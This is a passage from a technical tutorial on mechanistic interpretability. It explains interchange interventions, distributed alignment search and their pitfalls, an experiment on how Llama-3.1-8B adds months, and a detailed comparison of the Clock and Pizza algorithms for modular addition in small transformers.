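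Suppose a language model can answer "What month is six months after August?" and similar questions about weekdays. August is month 8, and $8 + 6 = 14$, which corresponds to February. One candidate algorithm stores the raw sum, 14, and later converts it to whatever cycle the question is about. Another reduces the sum immediately and stores $14 \bmod 12 = 2$. Both give the right month. The test has five steps:

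1. **Name a variable in the candidate.** Here it is the stored result of the addition.
2. **Locate it in the model.** The researcher proposes a layer, a token position and a set of directions in the residual stream that should hold this result.
3. **Choose two inputs.** The *source* supplies the new value, and the *base* receives it. The month question above can be the source, with "What day is three days after Friday?" as the base. The correct answer to the base question is Monday.
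4. **Swap.** The researcher runs the model on the source and saves the chosen part of its activations. The model then processes the base question with that part overwritten.
5. **Compare the answer with the predictions.** If Monday is day 1, the raw-sum candidate predicts $14 \bmod 7 = 0$, which is Sunday. The other candidate predicts day 2, Tuesday. An answer of Monday would mean that the swap had no effect.

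The choice of inputs determines whether the swap can separate the candidates. With "two months after March" as the source, both candidates store 5 and predict Friday. Any source sum above 12 would separate them. It also helps that neither candidate predicts Monday, because otherwise a swap that did nothing would look like a success. These are diagnostic inputs as before, except that each one is a pair.

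The researcher repeats the swap with many pairs and calculates the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps in which the model gives the answer the candidate predicts:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{model's answer after swap } i = \text{candidate's answer after swap } i\right].$$

### Finding where a network stores a variable

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the formal theory behind these tests, called *causal abstraction*, in general form. The theory treats both the candidate and the network as systems of variables that causally affect one another. An *alignment* specifies which part of the network corresponds to which variable in the candidate. Under a given alignment, the candidate is an abstraction of the network if every allowed intervention on the network has the same effect as the corresponding intervention on the candidate. *Interpretability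 at Scale* (2023) emphasises that a network implements an algorithm only relative to an alignment.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show how a poor alignment can make a correct candidate fail. Their example is a tiny network that computes "$x_1$ and $x_2$", with 1 for True and 0 for False. Its two hidden units are

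$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2,$$

and it answers True if $h_1 + h_2 > 1.8$. This gives the right answer for all four inputs. The candidate simply keeps the two inputs in separate variables, $V_1$ and $V_2$, and answers True if both are true.

Suppose the researcher aligns $V_1$ with $h_1$ and replaces its value in the base (0, 1) with its value from the source (1, 1). The candidate now has two true variables and predicts True. In the network, $h_1$ becomes 0.60 while $h_2$ stays at 0.94, and the total of 1.54 gives False. Yet the network keeps the inputs separate. Its hidden units are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so rotating them back gives two coordinates equal to $x_1$ and $x_2$. Swapping these coordinates always gives the predicted answer.

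The accuracy score makes the poor alignment look better than it is. There are 32 possible swaps (four bases, four sources and two variables), and when the researcher swaps $h_1$ and $h_2$ directly, 30 of them (94%) match the candidate's predictions. But for 24 of the 32, the candidate predicts that the answer won't change, so a swap with no effect would score 75%. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives a similar example of a network that answers all four inputs correctly but has an interchange accuracy of 81.25%.

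In a large network nobody can guess the right rotation, so Geiger and colleagues learn it with a method called *distributed alignment search*. It keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts a rotation by gradient descent, so that swaps in the rotated coordinates produce the candidate's answers as often as possible. If the columns of a matrix $R$ are the chosen perpendicular directions, the new activation is

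$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + R\left(R^\top h_{\text{source}} - R^\top h_{\text{base}}\right).$$

Only the part of the base activation that lies along these directions changes.

Geiger and colleagues tested the method on a three-layer feed-forward network, which has no attention. The network received four objects, $w, x, y, z$, and had to output whether the pairs $(w, x)$ and $(y, z)$ had the same relation: both equal or both unequal. For example, (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are True, but (A, B, C, C) is False. Geiger and colleagues compared three candidate algorithms that all solve the task. The table gives the best interchange accuracy for each in a network with 16 units per layer and eight dimensions swapped. Chance is about 50%.

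| Variables the candidate stores | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether $w = x$ and whether $y = z$ | 100% | 57% | 50% |
| Whether $w = x$ | 90% | 56% | 50% |
| The identity of $w$ | 52% | 53% | 51% |

Among many alignments of the first candidate with groups of individual neurons, the best scored only 60%. A researcher who tested only such groups would probably have rejected a candidate that the rotation supports. However, Geiger and colleagues calculated the table's scores on the same data they used to fit the rotations, so scores on new pairs would be stronger evidence.

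A perfect score can also leave the meaning of a variable unclear. In a second experiment, BERT classified whether one sentence implied another. The two sentences differed by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". The researchers found a part of layer 9 that behaved exactly like a variable for whether the first word implies the second. They then learned another rotation that split this part almost perfectly into the identities of the two words. It seems that BERT stored both words there and had not yet computed the relation between them. The same check failed on the equality network (51%), which suggests that this network does store whether the objects are equal.

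### How Llama adds months

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) applied interchange interventions to a similar choice between two candidate algorithms in Meta's openly available language model Llama-3.1-8B. Earlier work had found that language models represent months and weekdays as points on a circle, so the model might answer "six months after August" by moving halfway around the circle. Or it might add 8 and 6 as ordinary numbers and then convert the sum to a month.

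The researchers asked the model about months, weekdays and hours of the day, with offsets of up to two full cycles, and included plain sums such as "6+8=". The model's errors already suggested that it used ordinary addition. It answered every month question correctly when the sum was at most 12, but only 55% of them when the answer had to wrap around to the start of the year. If the model were moving around a circle instead, both cases should be equally easy.

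Feucht and colleagues then used distributed alignment search to locate the starting month, the offset and the answer in the residual stream at the last token. For each task, they used 4,096 pairs of prompts that the model answered correctly, keeping 512 for testing. Just before the MLP in layer 18, they could swap the starting month with 93.4% accuracy and the offset with 97.5%. Just after it, accuracy for the starting month dropped by about 80 points, and they could swap the answer with 85.2% accuracy. Weekdays and hours gave similar results, with at least 94% accuracy for all three variables. In plain addition, they could swap the answer with 96.6% accuracy, but the two numbers being added with only about 62% and 64%.

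These swaps show where the result is but not what form it takes, since the raw sum 14 and the month February would both pass. Swaps between different tasks can distinguish the two. The researchers tested this distinction by swapping between plain addition and each of the other tasks, though they did not run the month-to-weekday swap in the example above.

When the researchers moved the model's internal result for "six months after August" into a plain addition prompt, the raw-sum candidate predicted an answer of 14 and the reduced-sum candidate predicted 2. Llama gave the raw sum in more than 60% of such swaps, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. It never answered with a month. It also distinguished sums of 9 and 21, although both correspond to September. They suggest that the extra 100 appears because month questions never require the model to represent the hundreds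 digit.

Even when the model answered a month question wrongly, the same swap revealed the correct sum (30 for "twenty months after October") 63% of the time. Many of the model's mistakes therefore seem to occur after it has added correctly, when it converts the sum to a month.

Swaps in the opposite direction also worked. Moving the result of "6+8=" into a month question made the model answer February. The success rate was close to the model's normal accuracy on the month task and at least 40% on all three tasks. So the later layers can convert a raw sum, which would be unnecessary if earlier layers always reduced it first.

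The evidence is weaker for weekdays. The sums from weekday questions were consistently four higher than expected, as if Monday were day 5. Feucht and colleagues adopted this numbering for their weekday swaps, but in another experiment they counted from Saturday as day 0 because that gave the most consistent results. Fitting the numbering to the results makes a match easier to achieve. If Monday is day 5, the raw sum of 14 in the earlier example would correspond to Wednesday and the stored 2 to Friday.

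To see how the model represents a sum $n$, the researchers trained probes to read $\sin(2\pi n/T)$ and $\cos(2\pi n/T)$ from its activations for different periods $T$. Together these give the position of $n$ on a circle, which repeats every $T$ numbers. A period of 2 gives the parity of the sum, and a period of 10 gives its last digit. They focused on periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal numbers rather than weeks or years. They then changed the activations in month, weekday and hour questions to match the positions for a different sum. This usually changed the answer as predicted, even though the probes were trained only on plain addition.

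They also found 28 neurons in the layer-18 MLP, about 0.2% of its neurons, that write to the directions holding the result. The table shows the model's accuracy when they set these neurons to zero and when they set all the others in that MLP to zero instead. The month, weekday and hour questions use offsets of up to one cycle.

| Task | Intact model | 28 neurons zeroed | All others in that MLP zeroed |
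|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% |
| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% |

Two of these neurons track whether the sum is odd or even. Zeroing only those two made the model give more probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity.

These results make ordinary addition much more likely than direct movement around a circle, at least for months and hours in this model. They also show that a circular representation doesn't imply a circular algorithm. The circle of months appeared at the token that names the month, but at the last token it did not appear reliably until layers 22 to 25, well after the addition. How the model converts the sum into a month remains unknown.

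### Activations the model never produces

A common objection to interventions is that they can put the model into a state that no real input would cause, so its response may be weak evidence of how it normally works. This happened in both failed swaps in the small "and" network, where the hidden units ended up at (0.60, 0.94), a combination that none of the four inputs produces. In one of these swaps, the second input was True in both the base and the source, so swapping it should have changed nothing, but the answer changed from True to False.

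Swapping between a base and source that have the same value for the variable but differ in other ways is a useful control, because a good alignment should leave the answer unchanged. In the rotated coordinates, every swap in this network passes this test and also produces a hidden state that belongs to a real input. In larger models, a swap is less artificial than setting a component to zero because it uses values the model computed, but the combination of old and new values can still be unlike any that real inputs produce.

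This objection applies more to strong interventions. Feucht and colleagues had to make the circular features ten times as large as normal to steer Llama, and the effect still varied a lot between prompts. They concluded that these features may not be enough to override the rest of the computation. Gatmiry and colleagues' test of the upper-bound explanation had a related problem, because it forced all of the first layer's attention onto one number, while trained models normally spread it over a few. They repeated the test with attention split equally among two, three or four numbers and found much the same pattern.

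### Components that hide each other's effects

Ablation can also miss a component that matters, because another component may do the same job. In the two-stage sorting models, for example, removing the second attention layer at a gap of 1 usually changed nothing. But forcing its attention could change the answer, as could forcing the first layer's bypass. Gatmiry and colleagues compare this to a vote between the two pathways. When both support the right number, removing one needn't affect the result.

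Researchers can detect redundant components by testing them together as well as separately. If removing A or B alone doesn't reduce performance but removing both does, they were probably substitutes. Forced attention and interchange interventions also help because they make one pathway support a different answer instead of disabling it. They may still miss a true backup, which stays inactive until the main component fails. To test for one, the researcher has to ablate the main component first and then intervene on the backup.

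### Directions that mislead

A further criticism, from Makelov and colleagues, is that swapping a learned set of directions can create "interpretability illusions" (cited in Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*). The swap may change the answer as predicted even though the model doesn't normally use those directions for that purpose.

For example, suppose one coordinate, $u$, is $-1$ or $+1$ depending on the variable of interest, but no later layer uses it. Another coordinate, $v$, strongly affects the answer but is always 0 on ordinary inputs. The base is at $(u, v) = (-1, 0)$ and the source at $(1, 0)$. Replacing the base's component along the diagonal direction $(1, 1)$ with the source's moves the base to $(0, 1)$. This changes $v$ from 0 to 1, so the answer changes. Swapping either coordinate by itself would not have changed the answer, because later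 layers don't use $u$ and $v$ is 0 in both inputs.

A search that rewards only successful swaps could choose this diagonal. A useful check is to split the direction into a part that later layers read and a part that they don't, then swap each separately. The check isn't conclusive, because even when a model really does spread a variable over many directions, later layers may not read some of them. Sutter and colleagues note that other researchers have disputed some of these criticisms. The example still shows that a swap can produce the right answer through a pathway that the model never uses on its own.

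### Alignment maps that fit anything

Distributed alignment search uses rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows more complicated maps between a network and an algorithm. Sutter and colleagues proved that the test becomes meaningless without some restriction on the map, because under their assumptions any algorithm that solves a task aligns perfectly with any network that solves it. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations in every layer, and that for each possible output, every layer has some activation that leads to it.

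If every input leaves a unique activation, an unrestricted map can act as a giant lookup table. It can identify the input from the activation, compute what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and select an activation that makes the network give that answer. The researcher would then credit the network with a computation that the map performs.

This also happens in practice. When Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation with a reversible neural network on the equality task, the drop in accuracy at the third layer disappeared, and the candidate that stores both equalities scored close to 100% in every layer. It scored more than 80% even on untrained networks with random weights. They also tested Pythia language models on sentences such as "Anna and Ben met for lunch, and Ben gave the keys to", where the right answer is Anna. With a flexible map, the candidate algorithm reached 100%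 on untrained models of every size they tried. It also aligned with trained models that were too small to learn the task.

Those scores came from held-out examples, so a separate test set doesn't solve the problem. Testing the method on an untrained network helps, because if it finds the algorithm there, its results on a trained network can't be relied on. When Geiger and colleagues ran this control with rotations, the search could not raise interchange accuracy above chance on a small random network, but it could when the hidden layer was far larger than the input. Rotations are safer than unrestricted maps, but they can also fit random structure given enough dimensions.

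Restricting the map to rotations assumes that networks store variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks do contain such variables. Rotations are therefore a reasonable default, but if a search with rotations fails, the network may still store the variable in another form. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map can be before it stops describing the network.

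The Llama study is less exposed to this problem than a single alignment score would be. Its maps used at most 16 dimensions for each variable, out of 4,096 in the residual stream. More importantly, the researchers trained the maps on each task separately, then combined the directions from two tasks to make swaps between those tasks. The search never optimised for those swaps, so it could not simply have learned to produce 14 when a month question supplied the result.

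### When several explanations pass

Even with a restricted map, more than one algorithm can pass the test. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux and colleagues) shows this in tiny networks. The equality experiment gave a milder example in a network with 32 units per layer, where the candidate that stores both equalities and the one that stores only $w = x$ each scored 99% in the first layer.

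Those two results are compatible, because a network that stores both equalities also stores the first. The larger candidate describes the network more completely, since the smaller one leaves the second pair for later processing without specifying how. Two candidates do conflict when they assign different values to the same part of the model. To decide between them, the researcher needs base and source inputs for which their predictions differ, as with month sums above 12.

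If neither candidate scores well over all inputs, each may still be right for some of them. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) merges such candidates into one causal model. If both candidates pass every swap anyone can devise, the interventions support what they have in common but don't show which is right where they differ.

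## Worked case: telling Clock from Pizza in modular addition

The small networks in this section learn only modular addition, which the month and weekday questions in the Llama experiments also require. Each network receives two whole numbers $a$ and $b$ from 0 to $p-1$, for a fixed $p$, and has to output $c = (a + b) \bmod p$.

A well-trained network answers all $p^2$ possible inputs correctly. Two candidate algorithms, Clock and Pizza, can both account for this, but they predict different logits and different effects of removing part of the network.

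### Numbers on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) discovered the algorithm now known as Clock. They trained a one-layer transformer with $p = 113$ on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The model soon got its training pairs right but needed about 10,000 passes through them before it could answer the remaining pairs, a delay called *grokking*.

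The embeddings gave the first clue to the algorithm. The model had arranged the numbers on several circles, and on each circle the embedding of $a$ is

$$E_a = (\cos wa,\ \sin wa), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{p}.$$

The whole number $k$ is the circle's *frequency*, and each step from one number to the next covers $k/p$ of a full turn. With $p = 12$ and $k = 1$, the circle is an ordinary clock face. With $k = 5$, the neighbours of 0 on the circle are 5 and 7. The model relied on five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

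### The Clock algorithm

Clock adds the angles of the two numbers. The coordinates of the resulting point follow from the standard trigonometric identities:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb,$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb.$$

Each term multiplies something that depends on $a$ by something that depends on $b$. An attention head can do this, because it multiplies the values at one position by weights that may depend on another. The model then scores each possible answer $c$ by taking the dot product of this point with $(\cos wc, \sin wc)$, which gives the logit

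$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos(w(a+b))\cos wc + \sin(w(a+b))\sin wc = \cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

On a single circle with $p = 59$, the right answer scores 1 and the next-best answers score 0.994. Adding the logits from several circles widens this gap, because an answer that is close to the right one on one circle is usually far from it on another. With frequencies 17, 3 and 44, the right answer scores 3 in total and no other answer scores more than 1.94.

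Nanda and colleagues found that a weighted sum of these cosines explained 95% of the variance in their model's logits. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the logits sharply increased the model's error, while deleting all other frequencies reduced it by 70%.

### The Pizza algorithm

Zhong and colleagues described an alternative that starts from the same circles but never multiplies the two inputs. Pizza averages the two embeddings, which gives the point halfway between them:

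$$\frac{E_a + E_b}{2} = \cos\!\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

The midpoint lies inside the circle. Its direction depends on $a+b$, but its angle is half the required angle, and a negative cosine factor rotates it by 180 degrees. Doubling the angle fixes both problems, since the 180-degree rotation becomes a full turn.

An MLP layer can double the angle approximately by using absolute values. Let $(x, y)$ be the midpoint, $r$ its distance from the centre and $t$ its angle. Then

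$$|x| - |y| = r\,(|\cos t| - |\sin t|) \approx r \cos 2t.$$

The approximation of $\cos 2t$ is never off by more than 0.17. The same calculation with axes turned by 45 degrees gives $r \sin 2t$. The MLP can build absolute values from ReLU, the function that sets negative numbers to zero, because $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$. Scoring the answers as before gives

$$Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\!\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

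This is the Clock logit multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre. The table shows three pairs whose sum is 8, on a clock face with $p = 12$ and $k = 1$.

| Pair | Midpoint | Clock logit for 8 | Pizza logit for 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | On the rim, at 4 | 1 | 1 |
| (3, 5) | Towards 4, 87% of the way to the rim | 1 | 0.87 |
| (1, 7) | At the centre | 1 | 0 |

All midpoints for the answer 8 lie on the line from 4 to 10 through the centre. Points nearer to this line than to any other answer's line form two opposite slices, which gave Pizza its name. For (3, 5), the answers 7 and 9 score 0.75, which is lower than the score for 8. For (1, 7), every answer scores 0. The pairs (2, 8) and (3, 9) have the same midpoint as (1, 7), so Pizza can't distinguish the three pairs on this circle.

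When $p$ is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. With $p = 59$, the smallest possible value of the extra factor is 0.027.

Zhong and colleagues define Pizza by this factor rather than by a particular circuit in the MLP. They prove that any linear combination of the coordinates of $E_a$ and $E_b$ that is symmetric in the two inputs has a factor of $\cos(w(a-b)/2)$. Many circuits that begin by adding the embeddings could therefore show the same pattern.

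### Two networks and two metrics

Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers with $p = 59$, each trained on 80% of the pairs. Model A has constant attention, so its attention layer just adds information from the two inputs with fixed weights. Model B has ordinary attention. The evidence points to Pizza for Model A and Clock for Model B. (One sentence of the paper, at the start of its fourth section, swaps the two labels.)

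To compare networks automatically, the researchers defined two metrics. *Gradient symmetricity* measures whether a small change to either embedding affects a logit in the same way:

$$s_g = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(a,b,c)\in S} \text{sim}\!\left(\frac{\partial Q_{abc}}{\partial E_a},\ \frac{\partial Q_{abc}}{\partial E_b}\right).$$

Here $Q_{abc}$ is the logit for answer $c$ on input $(a, b)$, and $S$ is a random sample of 100 triples $(a, b, c)$. The function sim is the cosine similarity of two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

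Pizza uses only the sum $E_a + E_b$, so its two gradients are identical and it scores 1. For an ideal Clock with one circle, write the coordinates of $E_a$ as $(a_x, a_y)$, and likewise for $b$ and $c$. The logit is then

$$Q = (a_x b_x - a_y b_y)\,c_x + (a_x b_y + a_y b_x)\,c_y,$$

and differentiating with respect to $a_x$ and $a_y$ gives

$$\frac{\partial Q}{\partial E_a} = (b_x c_x + b_y c_y,\ b_x c_y - b_y c_x) = (\cos w(c-b),\ \sin w(c-b)).$$

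By symmetry, the gradient for $b$ is $(\cos w(c-a), \sin w(c-a))$. Both gradients have length 1 and the angle between them is $w(a-b)$, so their cosine similarity is $\cos(w(a-b))$. On the clock face, the similarity is 1 for (4, 4), 0.5 for (3, 5) and −1 for (1, 7). It averages zero over all pairs.

*Distance irrelevance* measures how little the logit for the correct answer depends on the difference between the inputs. If $L_{i,j}$ is this logit for the input $(i, j)$, then

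$$q = \frac{\frac{1}{p}\sum_{d} \text{std}_i\,(L_{i,\,i+d})}{\text{std}_{i,j}\,(L_{i,j})}.$$

The numerator is the average standard deviation among pairs with the same difference, and the denominator is the standard deviation over all pairs. In an ideal Pizza, pairs with the same difference have the same logit, so $q = 0$. An ideal Clock gives every correct answer the same logit, so $q$ is undefined (0/0). A real Clock's $q$ therefore depends only on how its logits deviate from this ideal, and it will be close to 1 if those deviations are unrelated to the difference.

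| Metric | Ideal Clock | Ideal Pizza | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 0% | 100% | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | Undefined; near 1 in practice | 0 | 0.17 | 0.85 |

Model A matches Pizza on both metrics, but its gradient symmetricity is weak evidence for Pizza specifically. With constant attention, the MLP receives the sum of the two inputs' contributions, plus a copy of the second embedding that bypasses the attention layer. If that copy has little influence, the gradients for the two inputs will be nearly identical whatever the MLP does. Zhong and colleagues therefore use gradient symmetricity to rule out Clock and treat distance irrelevance as the decisive test for Pizza.

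Model B fits Clock much better than Pizza, but it isn't an ideal Clock. For an ideal Clock with a single circle, the average over 100 random triples would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so chance can't explain Model B's score of 33%. Some of Model B's computation must treat the inputs more symmetrically than the Clock formula does.

There is also no single cut-off between the algorithms. Zhong and colleagues give 0 to 0.4 as the typical distance irrelevance of Pizza and 0.4 to 1 as that of Clock, but they use 0.6 as the threshold between the two. A model that scores 0.5 is therefore in the typical Clock range but on the Pizza side of the threshold. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, computed both metrics over all inputs and found that neither always separates networks with constant attention from those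 with trainable attention. They argue, as does *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), that both types of network implement one algorithm.

### Isolating single circles

A network adds up the logits from several circles, so one circle can hide the weaknesses of another. Zhong and colleagues therefore used an ablation they call *circle isolation*. They kept only two principal components of the embeddings at a time, where the principal components are the directions along which the embeddings vary most. Each pair contained one circle, and they left the rest of the network unchanged.

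With one circle, Model A answered 32.8% of the inputs correctly, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of $a - b$. Pizza is expected to fail this way when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. Model B's accuracy didn't depend on $a - b$. When the researchers kept the first six components, which contain three circles, Model A reached 91.4% and Model B 100%.

Model A's three main circles, with frequencies 17, 3 and 44, compensate for one another. Two numbers that differ by 26 are 7.49 turns apart on the first circle, so they sit almost exactly opposite each other and the Pizza factor is 0.03. For the same pair, the factor is 0.53 on the second circle and 0.34 on the third.

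The researchers also compared Model A's isolated logits with both formulas, over all 205,379 combinations of $a$, $b$ and $c$. For each circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%. The formulas differ only by a factor that depends on $a - b$, so the Clock formula would explain about 80% of the variance even for an ideal Pizza. The 75% therefore doesn't mean that Model A is partly a Clock, but a researcher who had tested only the Clock formula could easily have taken it as a fairly good match.

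After isolation, Model B's correct-answer logits varied with $a + b$, which neither formula predicts. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the network adds the angles almost perfectly but that its final scoring step is inexact when only one circle is left. Pairs with the same sum would then have the same error.

### How the MLP doubles the angle

Zhong and colleagues' formula with absolute values is the simplest way to double an angle, but trained networks use many more neurons. One related network without attention used 44 hidden units for a single circle. The researchers confirmed numerically that the units' combined output was close to a wave of twice the frequency, but they did not explain why the network had learned those particular weights.

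In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with constant attention and $p = 59$, and studied one in detail. Most of its neurons respond mainly to one frequency. Each neuron's phase $\phi$ determines which direction of the midpoint activates it most, and the neuron's effect on the logits has a phase of almost exactly $2\phi$. The phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle.

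Summing over these neurons approximates the integral

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2} + \phi\right)\right]\cos(wc + 2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

Each neuron contributes one rectangle to the area under the curve. The neuron's phase determines where the rectangle's height is measured, and its weights determine the width. The integral does not include the midpoint's distance from the centre. Multiplying the integral by that distance gives the Pizza logit.

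For the four frequencies in this model, the sum over neurons differed from the integral by 3% to 5% of the integral's average size. Yip and colleagues also used the weights alone to prove an upper bound on this error, without running the network on every input. The bound was between 48% and 70%, which is loose but better than the 100% error of predicting zero everywhere.

When the analysis was repeated on 151 random seeds, 100 models had the same main frequency in the input and output of every relevant neuron. For 82% of the 358 circles in these models, all the measured integration errors were below 10%. Integration therefore describes most of these networks well, but not all.

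### Pizzas whose logits look like Clock

Yip and colleagues' main model has constant attention, so it can't use attention to multiply the inputs as Clock does. Yet the Clock formula explained 98% of the variance in its logits, while the Pizza formula explained only 86%.

The explanation is a second circle that repairs Pizza's weakness. Zhong and colleagues had already found such circles in Model A and called them *accompanying pizzas*. An accompanying circle has twice the frequency of the main one, so numbers that were opposite each other become neighbours. The network reads its midpoint directly, without doubling the angle, and with the sign reversed. This contributes

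$$A_c = -\cos(w(a-b))\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The next table adds one third of this contribution to the Pizza logit for the answer 8. The weight of one third is only illustrative.

| Pair | Pizza | Accompanying pizza | Pizza plus one third of the accompanying pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | 1 | −1 | 0.67 |
| (3, 5) | 0.87 | −0.5 | 0.70 |
| (1, 7) | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |

The network can now produce the correct output for (1, 7), and its logits depend much less on the difference between the inputs. With these weights, the Clock formula would explain about 98% of the variance over all inputs and the Pizza formula about 89%, close to the values Yip and colleagues measured.

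Splitting ReLU into two parts, $x/2$ and $|x|/2$, revealed the source of the discrepancy. The logits from the absolute-value part alone fitted the Pizza formula with an $R^2$ of 0.99, against 0.85 for the Clock formula. Most neurons also carry a weaker wave at twice their main frequency, and these waves' contribution has the same form as $A_c$. Across the other seeds, the second-strongest frequency was twice the main one in about 84% of neurons.

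Accompanying pizzas matter less in Model A, where removing them reduced accuracy from 100% to 99.7%. That is still higher than the 91.4% from keeping only six components, perhaps because the rest of the embedding stayed in place. Removing such a circle from a network with constant attention after 600 passes through the data caused a larger drop, from 99.7% to 97.9%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the extra circles develop early to help with opposite pairs, and that weight decay later shrinks them. This would fit the difference between the two studies, since Yip and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.01 and Zhong and colleagues used 2, but nobody has tested this explanation by varying only the weight decay.

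These results also affect how strongly the original evidence supports Clock. Nanda and colleagues' 95% fit is too high for a plain Pizza, but a Pizza with accompanying circles could reach it. Deleting frequencies doesn't distinguish the candidates either, because both use the same circles. Their finding that two of the four attention heads approximately compute products of waves is better evidence, since Clock requires this multiplication and Pizza doesn't.

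### Varying attention and width

Models A and B differ in whether they can adjust their attention, so Zhong and colleagues trained networks between these extremes. They replaced each attention pattern $M$ with

$$M' = \alpha M + (1-\alpha) J,$$

where $J$ is a matrix of ones. The *attention rate* $\alpha$ is 0 for constant attention and 1 for ordinary attention. (Yip and colleagues' background section states this the wrong way round.)

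In one-layer networks of width 128, low attention rates led to Pizza and high ones to Clock, with a clear transition between them. The researchers then varied the width from 32 to 512 and fitted two lines to locate the boundary. One line separated networks by whether gradient symmetricity was above 98%, and the other by whether distance irrelevance was below 0.6. By either measure, wider networks needed a higher attention rate to learn Clock.

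Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the balance between the attention and linear layers. Widening a network makes its linear layers more capable, but each attention weight remains a single number. If they are right, a wide enough network might learn Pizza even with ordinary attention. After several attempts at width 1,024, they obtained a network with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 99.5%. Ordinary attention therefore allows Clock but does not guarantee it. The same general pattern appeared when they changed the activation function, gave the two inputs separate embeddings, or added an equals sign to the input.

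The result can also depend on when in training the network is tested. In one network with ordinary attention, a pattern resembling Pizza appeared early in training and then gradually disappeared. A researcher who examined only an early checkpoint could have assigned the wrong algorithm to the final model.

A high distance irrelevance isn't enough to identify Clock. In another experiment, the researchers trained a network with no attention that received the two embeddings side by side instead of added together. Its distance irrelevance was generally very high, although most runs didn't have circular embeddings. When the researchers isolated the circles in a run that did, the pattern resembled Clock's but didn't match it. They didn't explain the algorithm behind it.

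### Hybrids and parallel copies

Some networks near the boundary have intermediate scores. Zhong and colleagues suggest that they could be hybrids, in which some circles follow Clock and others follow Pizza. This is possible because the logits from different circles add up. One could check by isolating each circle and comparing its logits with both formulas.

However, a network can have an intermediate score without being a hybrid. Strong accompanying circles also make a Pizza's logits depend less on $a - b$, so random imperfections account for more of the remaining variation and distance irrelevance rises. A single circle may also combine both methods, because real neurons needn't follow either formula exactly. These two metrics aren't enough to measure how much each mechanism contributes.

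Model A's three main circles, by contrast, are three copies of one algorithm running in parallel, each with its own frequency. "Pizza" describes all of them, but a full account of the network also has to list the frequencies, because they determine which pairs each copy handles badly. In the related network with 44 hidden units per circle, nearly every hidden unit served just one circle, so the copies hardly interfered with each other. Nanda and colleagues saw a similar division in their Clock model, where, for 433 of the 512 neurons, a single frequency explained more than 85% of the neuron's variance.

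### Networks without circular embeddings

Zhong and colleagues plotted the boundary between Clock and Pizza using only a minority of the networks they trained. They first removed every network whose embeddings were not close enough to circles, which left 34.31% of the one-layer networks, 9.95% of those with two layers, 11.55% of those with three and 6.08% of those with four.

The filter uses a score called *circularity*. For each of the first four principal components of the embeddings, the researchers calculated how much of its variation a single wave can explain, then averaged the four results. A network had to score at least 99.5%, and Models A and B both scored about 99.8%. The numbers lay along a line in some of the excluded networks and formed a looping three-dimensional curve in others. The paper doesn't determine how these networks add.

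The label "non-circular" therefore covers whatever is left over, which may include several algorithms and even some networks that do use circles. If two circles are about the same size, the principal components can blend their waves, which lowers the score even though both circles are present. Searching for individual frequencies, as Nanda and colleagues did in their embeddings, would be less sensitive to this problem.

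The percentages also come from networks with many different attention rates and, in some experiments, widths, so they don't give the probability of a circular solution for any one setup. But they do mean that a statement such as "high attention rates produce Clock" applies only to networks that passed the filter, and the researchers report that deeper networks are more likely to fail it.

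## Checking whether two candidates are really different: the dispute over Clock and Pizza

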